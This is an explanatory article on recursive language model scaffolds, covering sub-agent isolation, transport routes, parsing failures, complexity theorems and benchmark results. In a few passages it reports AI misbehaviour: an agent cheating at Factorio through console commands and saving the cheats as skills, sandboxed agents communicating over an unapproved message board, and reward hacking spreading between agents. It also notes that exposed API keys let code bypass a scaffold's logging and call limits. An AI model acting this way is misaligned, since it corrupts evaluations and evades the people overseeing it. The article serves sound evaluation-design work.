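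Claude Code's sub-agents can run into this problem because they start in the main conversation's working directory. To avoid it, Anthropic offers worktrees, which are separate working copies of a code repository, so one agent's edits don't change the files another is reading. Someone then has to merge the copies, but the conflict becomes visible.

More context isn't always worse. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that agents often lose details when they pass context back and forth. In several business deployments, a single agent that loaded extra instructions as needed frequently did better than a group of sub-agents. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast. Many of the examples are customer-facing agents, where later steps build on earlier ones. Forty batches of accident reports have few such links, so sub-agents could easily do better on them.

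### Shared errors and leaks between test items

Comparing the children's answers is more useful when the children have less in common. Suppose each child misclassifies 10% of accidents, and the root calls three children for each accident and takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three inherit the same mistake and fail on the same accidents, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single child.

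Because each copy has its own context, errors in a child's discarded reasoning don't reach its siblings or its parent, as Yang and colleagues note, though a wrong final answer still does. For the same reason, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends asking for a sub-agent that hasn't seen the earlier discussion when unbiased analysis matters. But copies of one model have the same weights and tend to have trouble with the same cases, so their errors are never fully independent. A shared file or an inherited history makes them less so.

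Stored sessions cause a similar problem between test items. Suppose a benchmark has 20 long lists and 20 questions about each list. If every question starts a new session, the model has to label the list each time. If the session persists, the labels from the first question are still there, and the other 19 may need only ordinary code. This saves work in real use, but it makes the benchmark score depend on the order of the questions, and one wrong label can make many answers wrong.

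The 400 results then carry less information than 400 independent ones would. If results on the same list have a correlation of ρ, *m* questions about that list carry about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 20 questions per list and a correlation of 0.2, that is equivalent to about four independent questions per list, or about 83 in total. Error bars calculated as if all 400 results were independent will be less than half as wide as they should be.

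The leak is more direct when an evaluator runs each item several times to get an average. The first attempt's answer may still be in a variable or a file when the second attempt begins, possibly with feedback from the grader.

Prime Agent can also store memories and skills on disk, where they survive from one session to the next. Prime Intellect had it play Factorio, a game about building factories, and its production score rose from run to run as it saved better machine layouts. It then discovered that it could use console commands to put resources straight into its machines, and did so despite a recurring reminder not to cheat. The process that had been saving legitimate skills began to save more efficient ways of cheating. A later run that loads those skills can cheat from the start, so its score is a poor measure of how well the model plays. Prime Agent can undo such changes once somebody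 notices them.

Giving each agent its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, doesn't guarantee isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unapproved message board. Evaluators can check for leaks by putting a random string in one child's files and searching for it in everything the other children read or wrote, though finding no match doesn't prove there are no leaks.

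Agents can pass on behaviour as well as answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating spread between agents that could see each other's work, and that it carried over to a new problem much less when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

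## How do the calls travel, and can the route change a score?

Code in a REPL can't run a large language model by itself. When it reaches a line such as `llm_query(...)`, another program has to send the request to whoever runs the model, wait for the reply and pass it back. The route between the code and the model is called the transport. A perfect transport would deliver both the code's text and the child's reply unchanged, so the choice of route would affect only time and cost. Real transports have time limits, size limits and failures, which can affect accuracy.

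### One request over five routes

By default, the original developers' library runs the root's code in the same process as the scaffold. According to RLM's *LocalREPL*, the child-call function sends the first batch of 100 questions from the 10,000-question example over a TCP socket. This is a two-way connection that programs normally use across networks, but it also works within one machine. The LM Handler, the part of the scaffold that contacts the model provider, receives the batch, gets the child's labels from the provider and sends them back over the socket. The child-call function then returns the labels as a string.

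If the code runs in a cloud sandbox, the scaffold may be on a laptop that the sandbox can't reach. Daytona, a sandbox provider, solves this for DSPy's RLM by starting a small web server, the broker, inside the sandbox. The child-call function posts the batch to the broker and waits. The host (the machine with the scaffold) repeatedly checks the broker for new requests (polling), picks up the batch, calls the model and posts the labels back to the broker. RLM's *REPL Environments* describes the same pattern for another cloud provider. For a Docker container, an isolated environment on the host, RLM's *DockerREPL* describes a simpler route. The code contacts a proxy on the host, which forwards the request to the handler.

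codewhale-tui, a coding tool that runs in a terminal, uses no network connection between the code and the scaffold. It starts Python as a separate process and communicates through standard input and output, the channels that a program normally uses to read typed text and print results. The child-call function prints the batch as a single line that starts with a marker. The parent process recognises the marker, calls the model and writes the labels to Python's standard input. The marker contains a random session ID, so the parent won't mistake ordinary printed text for a request.

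A scaffold can also start a whole new agent for each child. ypi, an add-on that lets the coding agent Pi call itself, starts a new Pi process with the batch as its input. The child contacts the model provider directly, prints its answer and exits. The developers had tried a web server between Pi and a Python RLM, but dropped it as too complex.

Finally, a daemon (a program that runs in the background) can hold the child's session. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions in Claude Code, which are full conversations that continue without an open terminal. *Claude Code at 10 Parallel Agents* adds that a supervisor process keeps a log and a state file for each session and reconnects to the sessions after a restart. The feature is meant for people who manage several sessions, but a scaffold could use a similar daemon for child calls, sending the batch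 as a message and collecting the labels later.

### API keys, logs and limits

An API key is the password a program uses to call a model. Where the key is stored matters in an evaluation because code that can read it can call the model directly, bypassing the scaffold's log and its limit on child calls.

| Route | Where the key has to be | What can cross | Where to log and limit calls |
|---|---|---|---|
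| Same process | In the process that runs the code | Any Python object | The handler |
| Container or cloud sandbox | On the host | Text and simple data | The proxy or polling program on the host |
| Standard input and output | In the parent process | Text messages | The parent process |
| New process for each child | Within reach of every child | Text, files and settings | A log and counters shared by all the processes |
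| Background session | Within reach of every session | Text and files | The daemon |

The same-process route offers the least protection. LocalREPL blocks a few dangerous Python functions, but the code it runs shares the scaffold's memory and has unrestricted network access. A separate Python process doesn't need the key, but programmers often store keys in environment variables, which the process normally inherits from its parent unless the parent removes them.

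Limits are harder to enforce when each child is its own process, because no single program handles every call. ypi therefore limits the number of calls, the total cost and the total time across the whole tree of processes. It can measure cost only if the children return JSON, so switching to plain text turns off cost tracking.

Tools that run on the host, such as a search function, can be hard to make available to code in a sandbox. According to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the RLM library can't pass host functions into an isolated environment. The evaluator has to pass the function's source code instead, so the function runs inside the sandbox and any password it needs must be there too. Daytona's version keeps the function on the host and puts a stand-in with the same name in the sandbox, which forwards each call over the same route as the child requests. The restriction therefore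 comes from the RLM library, not from sandboxes in general.

### The same code can start a different child

In the RLM library, code can choose the model for a child call, as in `llm_query(prompt, model="gpt-5-mini")`. codewhale-tui accepts the same line but ignores the choice of model. Its batch function also won't run unless the code declares that the prompts are independent. A root that writes the batch call as the RLM library's documentation shows it would get an error message in place of every reply. The message includes what to add, so a root that follows it loses only one round.

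The setup can also affect what the child can do. Without the version-control tool jj, ypi's children can by default only read files, so a child that has to fix a bug can't save its fix. coderlm, which launches several companies' coding agents with RLM instructions, lists Claude as "non-recursive only" because Claude couldn't start nested Claude sessions. Comparing Claude with Codex in coderlm would therefore mean comparing an agent that can't call itself with one that can.

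### Calls that run out of time

Zhang and colleagues made all their child calls one after another, and they report that this accounts for most of the time in their slowest runs. In the OOLONG-Pairs run described earlier, Qwen3-Coder's eight batches took 77 seconds, or about 9.6 seconds each. If the 100 batches in the 10,000-question example took equally long, the total time would depend on how many the scaffold ran at once:

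| Calls at once | Time for 100 batches | Batches finished in 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 12 |
| 5 | 3.2 minutes | 60 |
| 10 | 96 seconds | 100 |
| 20 | 48 seconds | 100 |

With no time limit, all four settings would give the same labels for about the same price. With Prime Intellect's limit of 120 seconds per piece of code, the first two would not finish. If its variables survive the interruption, the root could still finish in nine rounds by running 12 batches per round. So a tight limit also tests how well the root plans around it.

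The route can use up some of that time. If a host polls a cloud sandbox once a second, each request waits half a second on average before the host picks it up. That adds 50 seconds to 100 sequential calls, but very little if the code sends all 100 together.

Longer time limits don't always lead to more delegation. Prime Intellect gave GPT-5-mini 120, 300 or 600 seconds per piece of code on mathematics problems, told it the limit, and advised it to use child calls for its reasoning. It still made very few, probably for reasons other than time, and the advice lowered its scores. The result is weak evidence about tasks such as OOLONG, where a run may need hundreds of calls.

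Running more calls at once can also exceed the provider's rate limit, the number of requests it accepts in a given period. Prime Intellect gave up on testing Xiaomi's Mimo-v2-flash because its rate limits were too strict to get meaningful results. The usual rate limits also apply to background sessions, according to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*.

### Failed calls and shortened text

When a child call fails in codewhale-tui, the function returns the error message as an ordinary string, so the program keeps running. In the 10,000-question loop, a failed batch would add one line to the list instead of 100 labels, and the root could detect the failure from the total of 9,901. With one question per child, however, the error message would replace one label, so the total would still be 10,000 and the only sign of the failure would be an odd extra class in the tally.

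Retries make such failures much rarer. If each call has a 1% chance of failing independently, a run with 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the scaffold retries each failed call once, this falls to about 1%. Real failures tend to cluster, for example during an outage, so an immediate retry will help less than in this example. A retry also repeats work if the first child finished and only its reply was lost. And if a scaffold retries whenever a reply is in the wrong format, the model gets a second attempt at the question, which can raise its score.

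Shortening the output usually makes a run longer rather than less accurate. codewhale-tui shows the root only the first 8,192 bytes of what the code prints. If the code prints a progress line for each of 1,000 children and then the total, the root won't see the total. It can print the total again in the next round, if it has one left.

Cutting off the model's own output does more damage. Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-235B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Running it as an RLM raised its OOLONG score from 30% to 38%, a smaller gain than their main models showed. They attribute this to several runs in which the reasoning used up the maximum output for a single call, leaving the answer unfinished.

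Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources available to each task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest setting. But tripling the resources from the strictest setting cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. The number of failed calls is therefore a poor estimate of lost points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model's API was slower at busy times, but it didn't measure this effect.

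### Answers lost in parsing

Once the root has an answer, the scaffold has to find it in the model's output, a step called parsing. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, `FINAL(...)` returns the text between the brackets, while `FINAL_VAR(...)` returns the contents of the variable named there. If the root stores 8,515 pairs in a variable called `pairs` and writes `FINAL(pairs)`, the user gets the word "pairs" instead of the stored data.

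Qwen3-Coder often made this kind of mistake, misusing `FINAL` in 16% of its turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%. These turns come from runs that Zhang and colleagues collected to train a smaller model, not from their benchmark runs. The percentages don't measure how many answers were lost, because a run has several turns and the root may correct a mistake in a later one.

A parsing problem can also reduce a model's score to zero, which could be mistaken for an inability to work as an RLM. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated some of the RLM experiments with other models, using 20 questions per task. At first, every RLM run with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed. The model put its reasoning between thinking tags, and the library's parser, written for output without such tags, missed the answers. Wang added a few lines to remove the tagged reasoning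 before parsing. With child calls but no deeper recursion, Kimi K2 then scored 90% on S-NIAH and 60% on OOLONG.

Formatting can also make the scaffold look better than it is. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% as a plain model and 42.1% as an RLM. Wang checked the plain model's replies and saw that they contained the answers, but in long explanations instead of the required format. At least part of the 42-point gain therefore came from answer formatting rather than better reading of the input.

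Scaffolds can make these errors less likely. Prime Intellect's version accepts an answer only from a particular variable, and only after the model has marked it as ready. Hugging Face's OpenEnv accepts that method as well as the two markers. If the root names a variable that doesn't exist, codewhale-tui prints an error and lets the root try again. So a model could score differently in two scaffolds even if it did the same work and reached the same answer in both.

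### How to test the route by itself

No controlled study seems to have varied only the transport. Anthropic's experiment changed the computing resources, and the parsing failures happened after the model's reply had arrived. The effect on accuracy of choosing, say, a socket over a broker is therefore unknown. The choice may well make no difference when every reply arrives complete and on time.

A simple test would be to save every child request from one run and replay them over two routes. In the first replay, a small program would stand in for the model and return prepared replies, as in codewhale-tui's own tests. These should include very long replies, slow ones and ones with unusual characters. Any difference in what the code receives must then come from the route.

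The second replay would use the real model, with the same settings and limits on both routes. The evaluator should alternate between the routes, so that busy periods affect both equally, and record time and cost separately from the share of correct labels. If both routes produce equally accurate labels but one takes twice as long, the route affects accuracy only under a time limit.

Replaying saved requests leaves out the root's reactions to delays and errors, so the last step is to compare complete runs, which takes many repetitions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a benchmark score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the attempt used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as predictable as possible.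 With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator would need to run the full benchmark about nine times on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

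## Why could several short contexts solve what one cannot?

Splitting up a task changes only how much text the model handles at once, because a child call has the same weights as the root and so no extra knowledge. Yang and colleagues prove that a series of short contexts can carry out a computation far too long for any one of them. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit differently in their November 2026 paper, arguing that models make fewer mistakes on short prompts of a familiar kind.

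### A stack of contexts

In Yang and colleagues' model, the scaffold keeps the contexts in a stack, a list in which only the last item is active. The stack starts with only the root context, which contains the user's task. Each call adds the child's context to the end of the list, and each return removes it, which makes the parent active again. The run ends when the root returns.

In one of their logic puzzles, the task is to determine whether five scientists can decide who joins a project without breaking any of five conditions. Four of the conditions concern Alice and Carol: Carol joins only if Alice does, Alice joins only if Carol does, at least one of them joins, and they don't both join. Puzzles of this kind are instances of a problem called SAT.

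The root can guess that Alice joins and call a child to work out the rest. The child guesses that Carol joins too and calls a child of its own, which returns "No" because Alice and Carol can't both join. The first child then tries leaving Carol out, but that breaks another condition, so it returns "No" to the root. The root then tries leaving Alice out, which fails in the same way, so the puzzle has no solution. With one child per guess, this search takes six child calls, but the stack never holds more than three contexts.

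Local space is the length of the longest context in the stack, max |*s*|, and global space is the total length of all the contexts, Σ |*s*|. If the three contexts have 400, 450 and 300 tokens, the local space is 450 and the global space is 1,150. Only the active context has to fit in the model's window, because the scaffold can store the suspended ones elsewhere. The theorems therefore limit local space but not global space.

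### What each level of recursion adds

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the resources a computer needs to solve them grow with the input length *n*. TIME(*T*) contains the problems a computer can solve in about *T* steps. SPACE(*S*) contains those it can solve with about *S* cells of memory, however long it takes. Yang and colleagues add RM(*S*, *D*), the problems a recursive model can solve with local space *S* and at most *D* contexts in the stack. In the formulas below, O(*S*) means at most a constant multiple of *S*, and A ⊆ B means that every problem in A is also in B.

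*D* counts the root, so *D* = 1 means no self-calls. A root with plain child calls has *D* = 2, which Zhang and colleagues call depth 1. Yang and colleagues' own introduction also uses "depth 1" for a single level of calls.

Theorem 2 covers a model without self-calls, whose text can only grow:

`TIME(O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), 1)`

A model with a context of *S* tokens can write at most *S* tokens, each drawing on at most *S* earlier ones. It therefore can't solve problems that need much more than *S*² steps.

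Theorem 3 allows a fixed number of levels:

`SPACE(S) ⊆ RM(O(S), O(1))`

A computer with *S* memory cells can overwrite them, so it can run for far more than *S* steps. For example, a counter with 30 binary digits can count past a billion. The proof needs only *D* = 2. A child simulates the computer step by step, and when its context fills up, it returns a compact description of the computer's current state. The root then starts a new child from that description.

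This is compaction carried out through calls, and it is exactly as powerful as compaction. Yang and colleagues show that no method confined to one context can solve problems outside SPACE(*S*), and that good summarisation is already enough to solve every problem in that class.

Theorem 1 removes the limit on depth:

`TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞)`

Here the model uses calls to work out what the simulated computer's memory contains, instead of storing that memory. To find what cell 7 contains after 1,000 steps, it first finds which cell the computer wrote to in step 1,000. If that was cell 7, further calls work out what the computer wrote there. Otherwise, cell 7 didn't change, so the model needs to find what it contained after 999 steps. The calls eventually reach step 0, when the memory contains only the input. Each context needs just the input and a few numbers, and *S* binary digits are enough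 to write any number below 2^*S*.

When *S* is a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the three results correspond to well-known classes:

| Recursion | Limit with local space *S* | Class for polynomial *S* |
|---|---|---|
| None, text only grows | Between TIME(*S*) and about TIME(*S*²) | P: solvable in a polynomial number of steps |
| Constant depth | SPACE(*S*) | PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
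| Unlimited depth | TIME(2^O(*S*)) | EXPTIME: solvable in an exponential number of steps |

A more elaborate scaffold can't raise the last two limits. Theorems 4 and 5 cover any scaffold with fixed rules, including ones that use tools or several models. If each call stores at most *L* symbols, and the tools and models have similar limits, the system can solve only problems in TIME(2^O(*L*)), or only those in SPACE(O(*L*)) with constant depth.

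### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe what some model could do, but a trained model may be far less capable. For each problem, the proofs construct a separate set of weights by hand, with the rules of the simulated computer built in. The resulting model uses an idealised form of attention and never makes a mistake. The proofs do not imply that training would find such weights.

The construction for unlimited depth is also impractically slow. With *S* = 30, it can simulate about a billion steps, but the stack may become about a billion contexts deep. It repeats the same calls many times, and the proof's bound on the number of calls has more than 600 million digits. Yang and colleagues note that storing answers for reuse would reduce the running time to exponential, but their basic model has nowhere to store them.

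*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) illustrates the value of such a store with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Plain recursion needs more than 200 million calls to find the 40th number because it keeps recalculating the earlier ones. A system that can look up its past answers needs about 40 calls. In an RLM, a Python dictionary in the REPL would be enough to store those answers.

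The theorems have a more basic limitation for long documents because they assume *S* ≥ *n*, so every context has room for the whole input, whereas RLMs are mostly for inputs that don't fit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a call still has to read its input, and that the difficulty in a needle-in-a-haystack test is getting at the relevant text. Their results apply best to problems with a short statement and a very long solution, such as logic puzzles and games, and much less to counting the entries in a ten-million-token list.

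When contexts are polynomial in length, a model with unlimited recursion depth can solve problems that it could not solve without recursion, because EXPTIME provably contains problems outside P. Unlimited depth has an advantage over constant depth only if EXPTIME also contains problems outside PSPACE, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

Such beliefs can turn out to be wrong. Since 1999, researchers had derived many results from the exponential time hypothesis, which says that some SAT puzzles take exponential time in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. That proof doesn't settle whether PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, but it is a reason to distinguish what is widely believed from what has been proved.

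### Is one level of calls enough for an RLM?

Yang and colleagues classify the original RLM as shallow recursion and conclude from Theorem 3 that it is no more powerful than summarisation. Zhang and colleagues call depth 1 "equally as expressive as higher depth RLMs". If both were right about the same machine, deeper recursion would be no more powerful than summarisation either, which would contradict the common belief that PSPACE and EXPTIME are different.

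The two papers count memory differently. In Yang and colleagues' upper bounds, *L* includes everything the scaffold stores for a call, including an RLM's REPL variables. If the REPL holds ten million tokens, *L* is at least ten million, even if the root's window is only 272,000. The SPACE(O(*L*)) limit still holds, but it no longer depends on the window's size. Treating the REPL as an outside tool doesn't exclude its variables from *L*, because tools in these theorems are fixed functions that keep no state between uses.

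With enough memory in the REPL, the root can manage the whole stack in code:

```python
stack = [task]
while stack:
    context = stack.pop()
    text = context + llm_query(context)
    kept, action, payload = split(text)
    if action == "call":
        stack += [kept, payload]
    elif stack:
        stack[-1] += payload
answer = payload
```

`split` separates the text to keep from the request or answer at the end. Every `llm_query` is a plain child call, so this program has depth 1 by Zhang and colleagues' count. But `stack` can hold thousands of suspended contexts, and the program follows the same call and return rules as the unlimited model. An RLM with one level of calls can therefore match deeper recursion in principle, if it has enough memory and its scaffold doesn't stop it early.

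Viriyasuthee also finds that rewritable memory increases what a system can compute, in this case when contexts have a fixed size. If each call in a hierarchy can make only a limited number of further calls and can't change earlier results, the system is only as powerful as a pushdown automaton, a simple machine whose memory is a single stack. Such a machine can check that brackets match, but not that a string consists of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. With external memory that the model can rewrite, the system can compute anything a computer can.

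Equal expressiveness is easy to achieve, though, because a REPL can run any program without making a child call. In this sense, even depth 0 is as expressive as any greater depth. Whether a real model does better with deeper recursion depends on which programs it writes, and only experiments can show that.

### Logic puzzles and Go

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on worked examples of the guess-and-backtrack search for SAT puzzles. The training puzzles were easy (4 to 19 conditions) or medium (20 to 30). In tests, the model correctly answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions, more than any it had trained on. Qwen3-235B, which is nearly 80 times as large, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4% on the same three levels with ordinary prompting. Guessing would score 50%.

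This comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training, because the larger models were only prompted. A better baseline would be the same small model, fine-tuned on the same searches written out in one long context. The 64% is also a weaker result than it looks, because a model that solved 28% of the hard puzzles and guessed on the rest would score the same. With only 100 puzzles per level, the margin of error is about nine points either way.

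The Go experiment includes the missing baseline. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. An exact solver produced the proofs, and Yang and colleagues used them to train small models from scratch, all with the same design and 3.2 million parameters. The models differed in the format of the proofs they were trained on. One format was a single running transcript. A second format, PENCIL, also used one context but erased each finished sub-proof and kept only its result, which is a form of compaction. The recursive format gave each sub-proof its own context.

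| Format | Ordinary positions (%) | Longer proofs than in training (%) | Longest active context, ordinary positions (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | 73.4 | 1.0 | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0 | 5.6 | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8 | 38.5 | 54 |

The models trained on the shortest proofs and were tested on the longest, which were about ten times as long on average. On these long proofs, the recursive format used more tokens in total than the single transcript, an average of 9,876 against 6,956.

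A proof counted as correct only if the model predicted every token. But the model saw the correct text up to each token, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. The 38.5% therefore measures how well the model learned the individual decisions and may be a poor guide to how often it would finish a long proof by itself.

Yang and colleagues also let the models run by themselves on 256 ordinary positions. The three formats produced almost equally accurate final answers, with 96.9% correct for the transcript, 96.5% for PENCIL and 99.2% for the recursive format. The gap widened when the proof also had to be valid, with scores of 81.6%, 90.6% and 96.9%, respectively.

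Yang and colleagues chose Go because it is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME when the board can be any size. But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the input, so this classification doesn't apply to a board fixed at 4×4. PENCIL's contexts were also short, so lack of room probably doesn't explain its 5.6% on longer proofs.

### Short, familiar prompts

Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits the Go result better. They describe a run as *locally in-distribution* if every model call in it gets a familiar kind of prompt that the model can handle, even when the task as a whole is new. The exact prompt doesn't have to appear in the training data.

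In the recursive Go format, each context covers one board and the results of the moves tried so far. Longer proofs need more contexts, about 316 on average compared with 35 in training, but each context looks much like the ones the model has seen. With a single transcript, the model has to continue a text far longer than most it trained on.

In the 10,000-question example, the root likewise splits an unusual prompt, with 10,000 questions to sort and count, into ordinary prompts with 100 questions to label. The root's job stays almost the same as the list grows, because it can use the same loop.

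This seems a more likely explanation for an RLM's gains on OOLONG than the theorems, because the lists fit easily in GPT-5's window and keeping a tally takes little memory. The explanation for BrowseComp-Plus is simpler. The input is far too long for the plain model's window, and the REPL gives the model access to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by comparing runs on short and long versions of the same tasks. In scaffolds that keep the input outside the prompt, the root call produced similar text for both versions. On OOLONG, the child calls' labels were about as accurate in the long version as in the short one. Zhang and colleagues also use the idea to train models.

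Zhang and colleagues judge whether a sub-task is familiar by whether the model solves it reliably. This weakens the evidence, because familiarity defined this way can't explain the reliability. A stronger test would be to measure familiarity in advance, for example by how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, and then check whether this measure predicts the model's accuracy.

### How errors add up

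More calls also mean more chances to go wrong. If errors are independent, 100 sub-answers that are each 99% reliable are all correct only 37% of the time. If a single long context gets the whole task right half the time, splitting the task into 100 pieces that must all be right is better only if each piece is more than 99.3% reliable. The Go model was roughly this reliable. It got 38.5% of proofs correct using an average of 316 contexts each, which works out to about 99.7% per context.

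A single context has the same problem, since a long chain of reasoning has just as many steps that can fail. Zhang and colleagues gave a trained model four tasks in a row, chosen from a set that it solved 97.5% of the time individually. If errors were independent, it would solve all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴). When one root worked through them in one growing history, it solved all four in only 55.2% of runs. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy, the model solved all four in 77.5% of runs.

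Many tasks can be solved even if a few sub-answers are wrong. If each of 100 sub-answers is 99% reliable, there is a 92% chance that at most two are wrong. Two errors can't change which of two labels is more common if one leads by ten. Errors matter much more in OOLONG-Pairs. In the run with 131 matching users, leaving out one user would remove 130 pairs from the answer.

Checking can help a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and triggers a second attempt that is also 99% reliable. The error rate per answer falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and all 100 are correct about 90% of the time. But some answers are much easier to check than others. A few lines of code can test a child's solution to a SAT puzzle against every condition, but checking a child's answer that no solution exists may mean repeating the whole search.

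These figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the root's instruction is ambiguous, and all 100 children misread it the same way in 1% of runs but make no mistakes in the other 99%. Each sub-answer is still 99% reliable, but all 100 are now correct in 99% of runs instead of 37%. In the runs that fail, every sub-answer is wrong, and a checker may make the same mistake.

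## What do the benchmark results show, and how much is due to the self-calls?

An RLM keeps the input outside the root's context window, and its code can start child calls. Researchers can separate the effects of these two features by removing the child calls and leaving the REPL in place, which gives an RLM of depth 0. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the model kept nearly all of the full RLM's gain on two of four tasks but none of it on OOLONG. A replication at Apple found a much smaller effect on OOLONG.

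### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, 50 from OOLONG, 20 from OOLONG-Pairs, and the 50 in CodeQA, which are multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The table shows the GPT-5 scores in percent, with the mean cost per question in brackets where they report one. The OOLONG-Pairs score is F1, which combines the share of the model's listed pairs that are correct with the share of all correct pairs that it listed.

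| Set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0† ($0.13) | 0.0† | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18.0† | 0.0† | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in prompt | 12.0† ($2.03) | 0.0† | 40.2 ($3.43) | 0.1 ($6.75) |
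| Claude Code, input in file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| RLM without child calls (depth 0) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with child calls (depth 1) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

† Some or all inputs were too long for the model.

OpenCode and Claude Code are both coding agents, but OpenCode ran on GPT-5 and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so Claude Code's scores also reflect a different model. The compaction baseline is weaker than it could have been because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries and used GPT-5 only for the final answer.

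The BrowseComp-Plus inputs don't fit in GPT-5's context window, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it answers research questions. Its score of 24.0 on CodeQA has the same problem, because the benchmark includes repositories that GPT-5 couldn't load.

### Keeping the input outside the window

On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM went from 0% to 88.0% without any child calls, and to 91.3% with them. The gain from child calls is five questions out of 150, which could easily be chance. OpenCode scored slightly higher than either version once it had the documents in a file.

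One of the published runs helps explain this. The question was who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, and the 1,000 documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 apparently recognised the stew as a Filipino dish, because it searched the documents for "dinengdeng", "bagoong" and similar words. The search turned up a promising article, and a child call on it returned the winner's name. Two more child calls confirmed the name, and the whole run cost about eight cents. GPT-5 found the answer mainly through its own knowledge and the keyword search, and the root could have printed the article and read it without a child call.

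The pattern on CodeQA is similar. With child calls, the RLM scored 38 points higher than plain GPT-5, and without them it still scored 34 points higher. Qwen3-Coder even scored higher without child calls (66.0) than with them (56.0).

### Labelling every line

OOLONG is different because the model has to understand nearly every line, and keyword searches are a poor substitute for reading them. The RLM scored 56.0 with child calls but 36.0 without them, below plain GPT-5's 44.0.

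That is the best evidence for self-calls in the table, but it comes from only 50 questions. The 12-point gain over plain GPT-5 is six questions, and the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 points if the two sets of runs are independent. OpenCode with the input in a file came within two questions of the RLM.

Child calls also raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs from 43.9 to 58.0, but the RLM had already gained almost 44 points without them. Part of the reason may be that F1 scoring gives generous partial credit. A model that misses 13 of 131 matching users and makes no other mistakes still scores about 90%, so rough keyword rules can earn a decent score if the model can return a list of thousands of pairs. OpenCode could run code on the same data but scored only 4.8. It may have struggled to write out the list, which an RLM can return directly from a variable, but Zhang and colleagues didn't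 test this separately.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated three of the four tasks at Apple with the same two models. The table shows how many points each team's RLM gained or lost when it could make child calls:

| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
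| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, child calls helped each model in one team's tests and hurt it in the other's, so they probably have no large effect on these tasks. OOLONG is the only task on which child calls helped every time.

The size of the OOLONG effect is much less certain. The teams got similar scores for GPT-5 with child calls (56.0 and 53.0) but very different scores without them (36.0 and 50.5). The prompt could have contributed to this gap, since Zhang and colleagues replaced the prompt's sample code with keyword searches when they removed child calls. With 50 questions, chance could also explain much of it.

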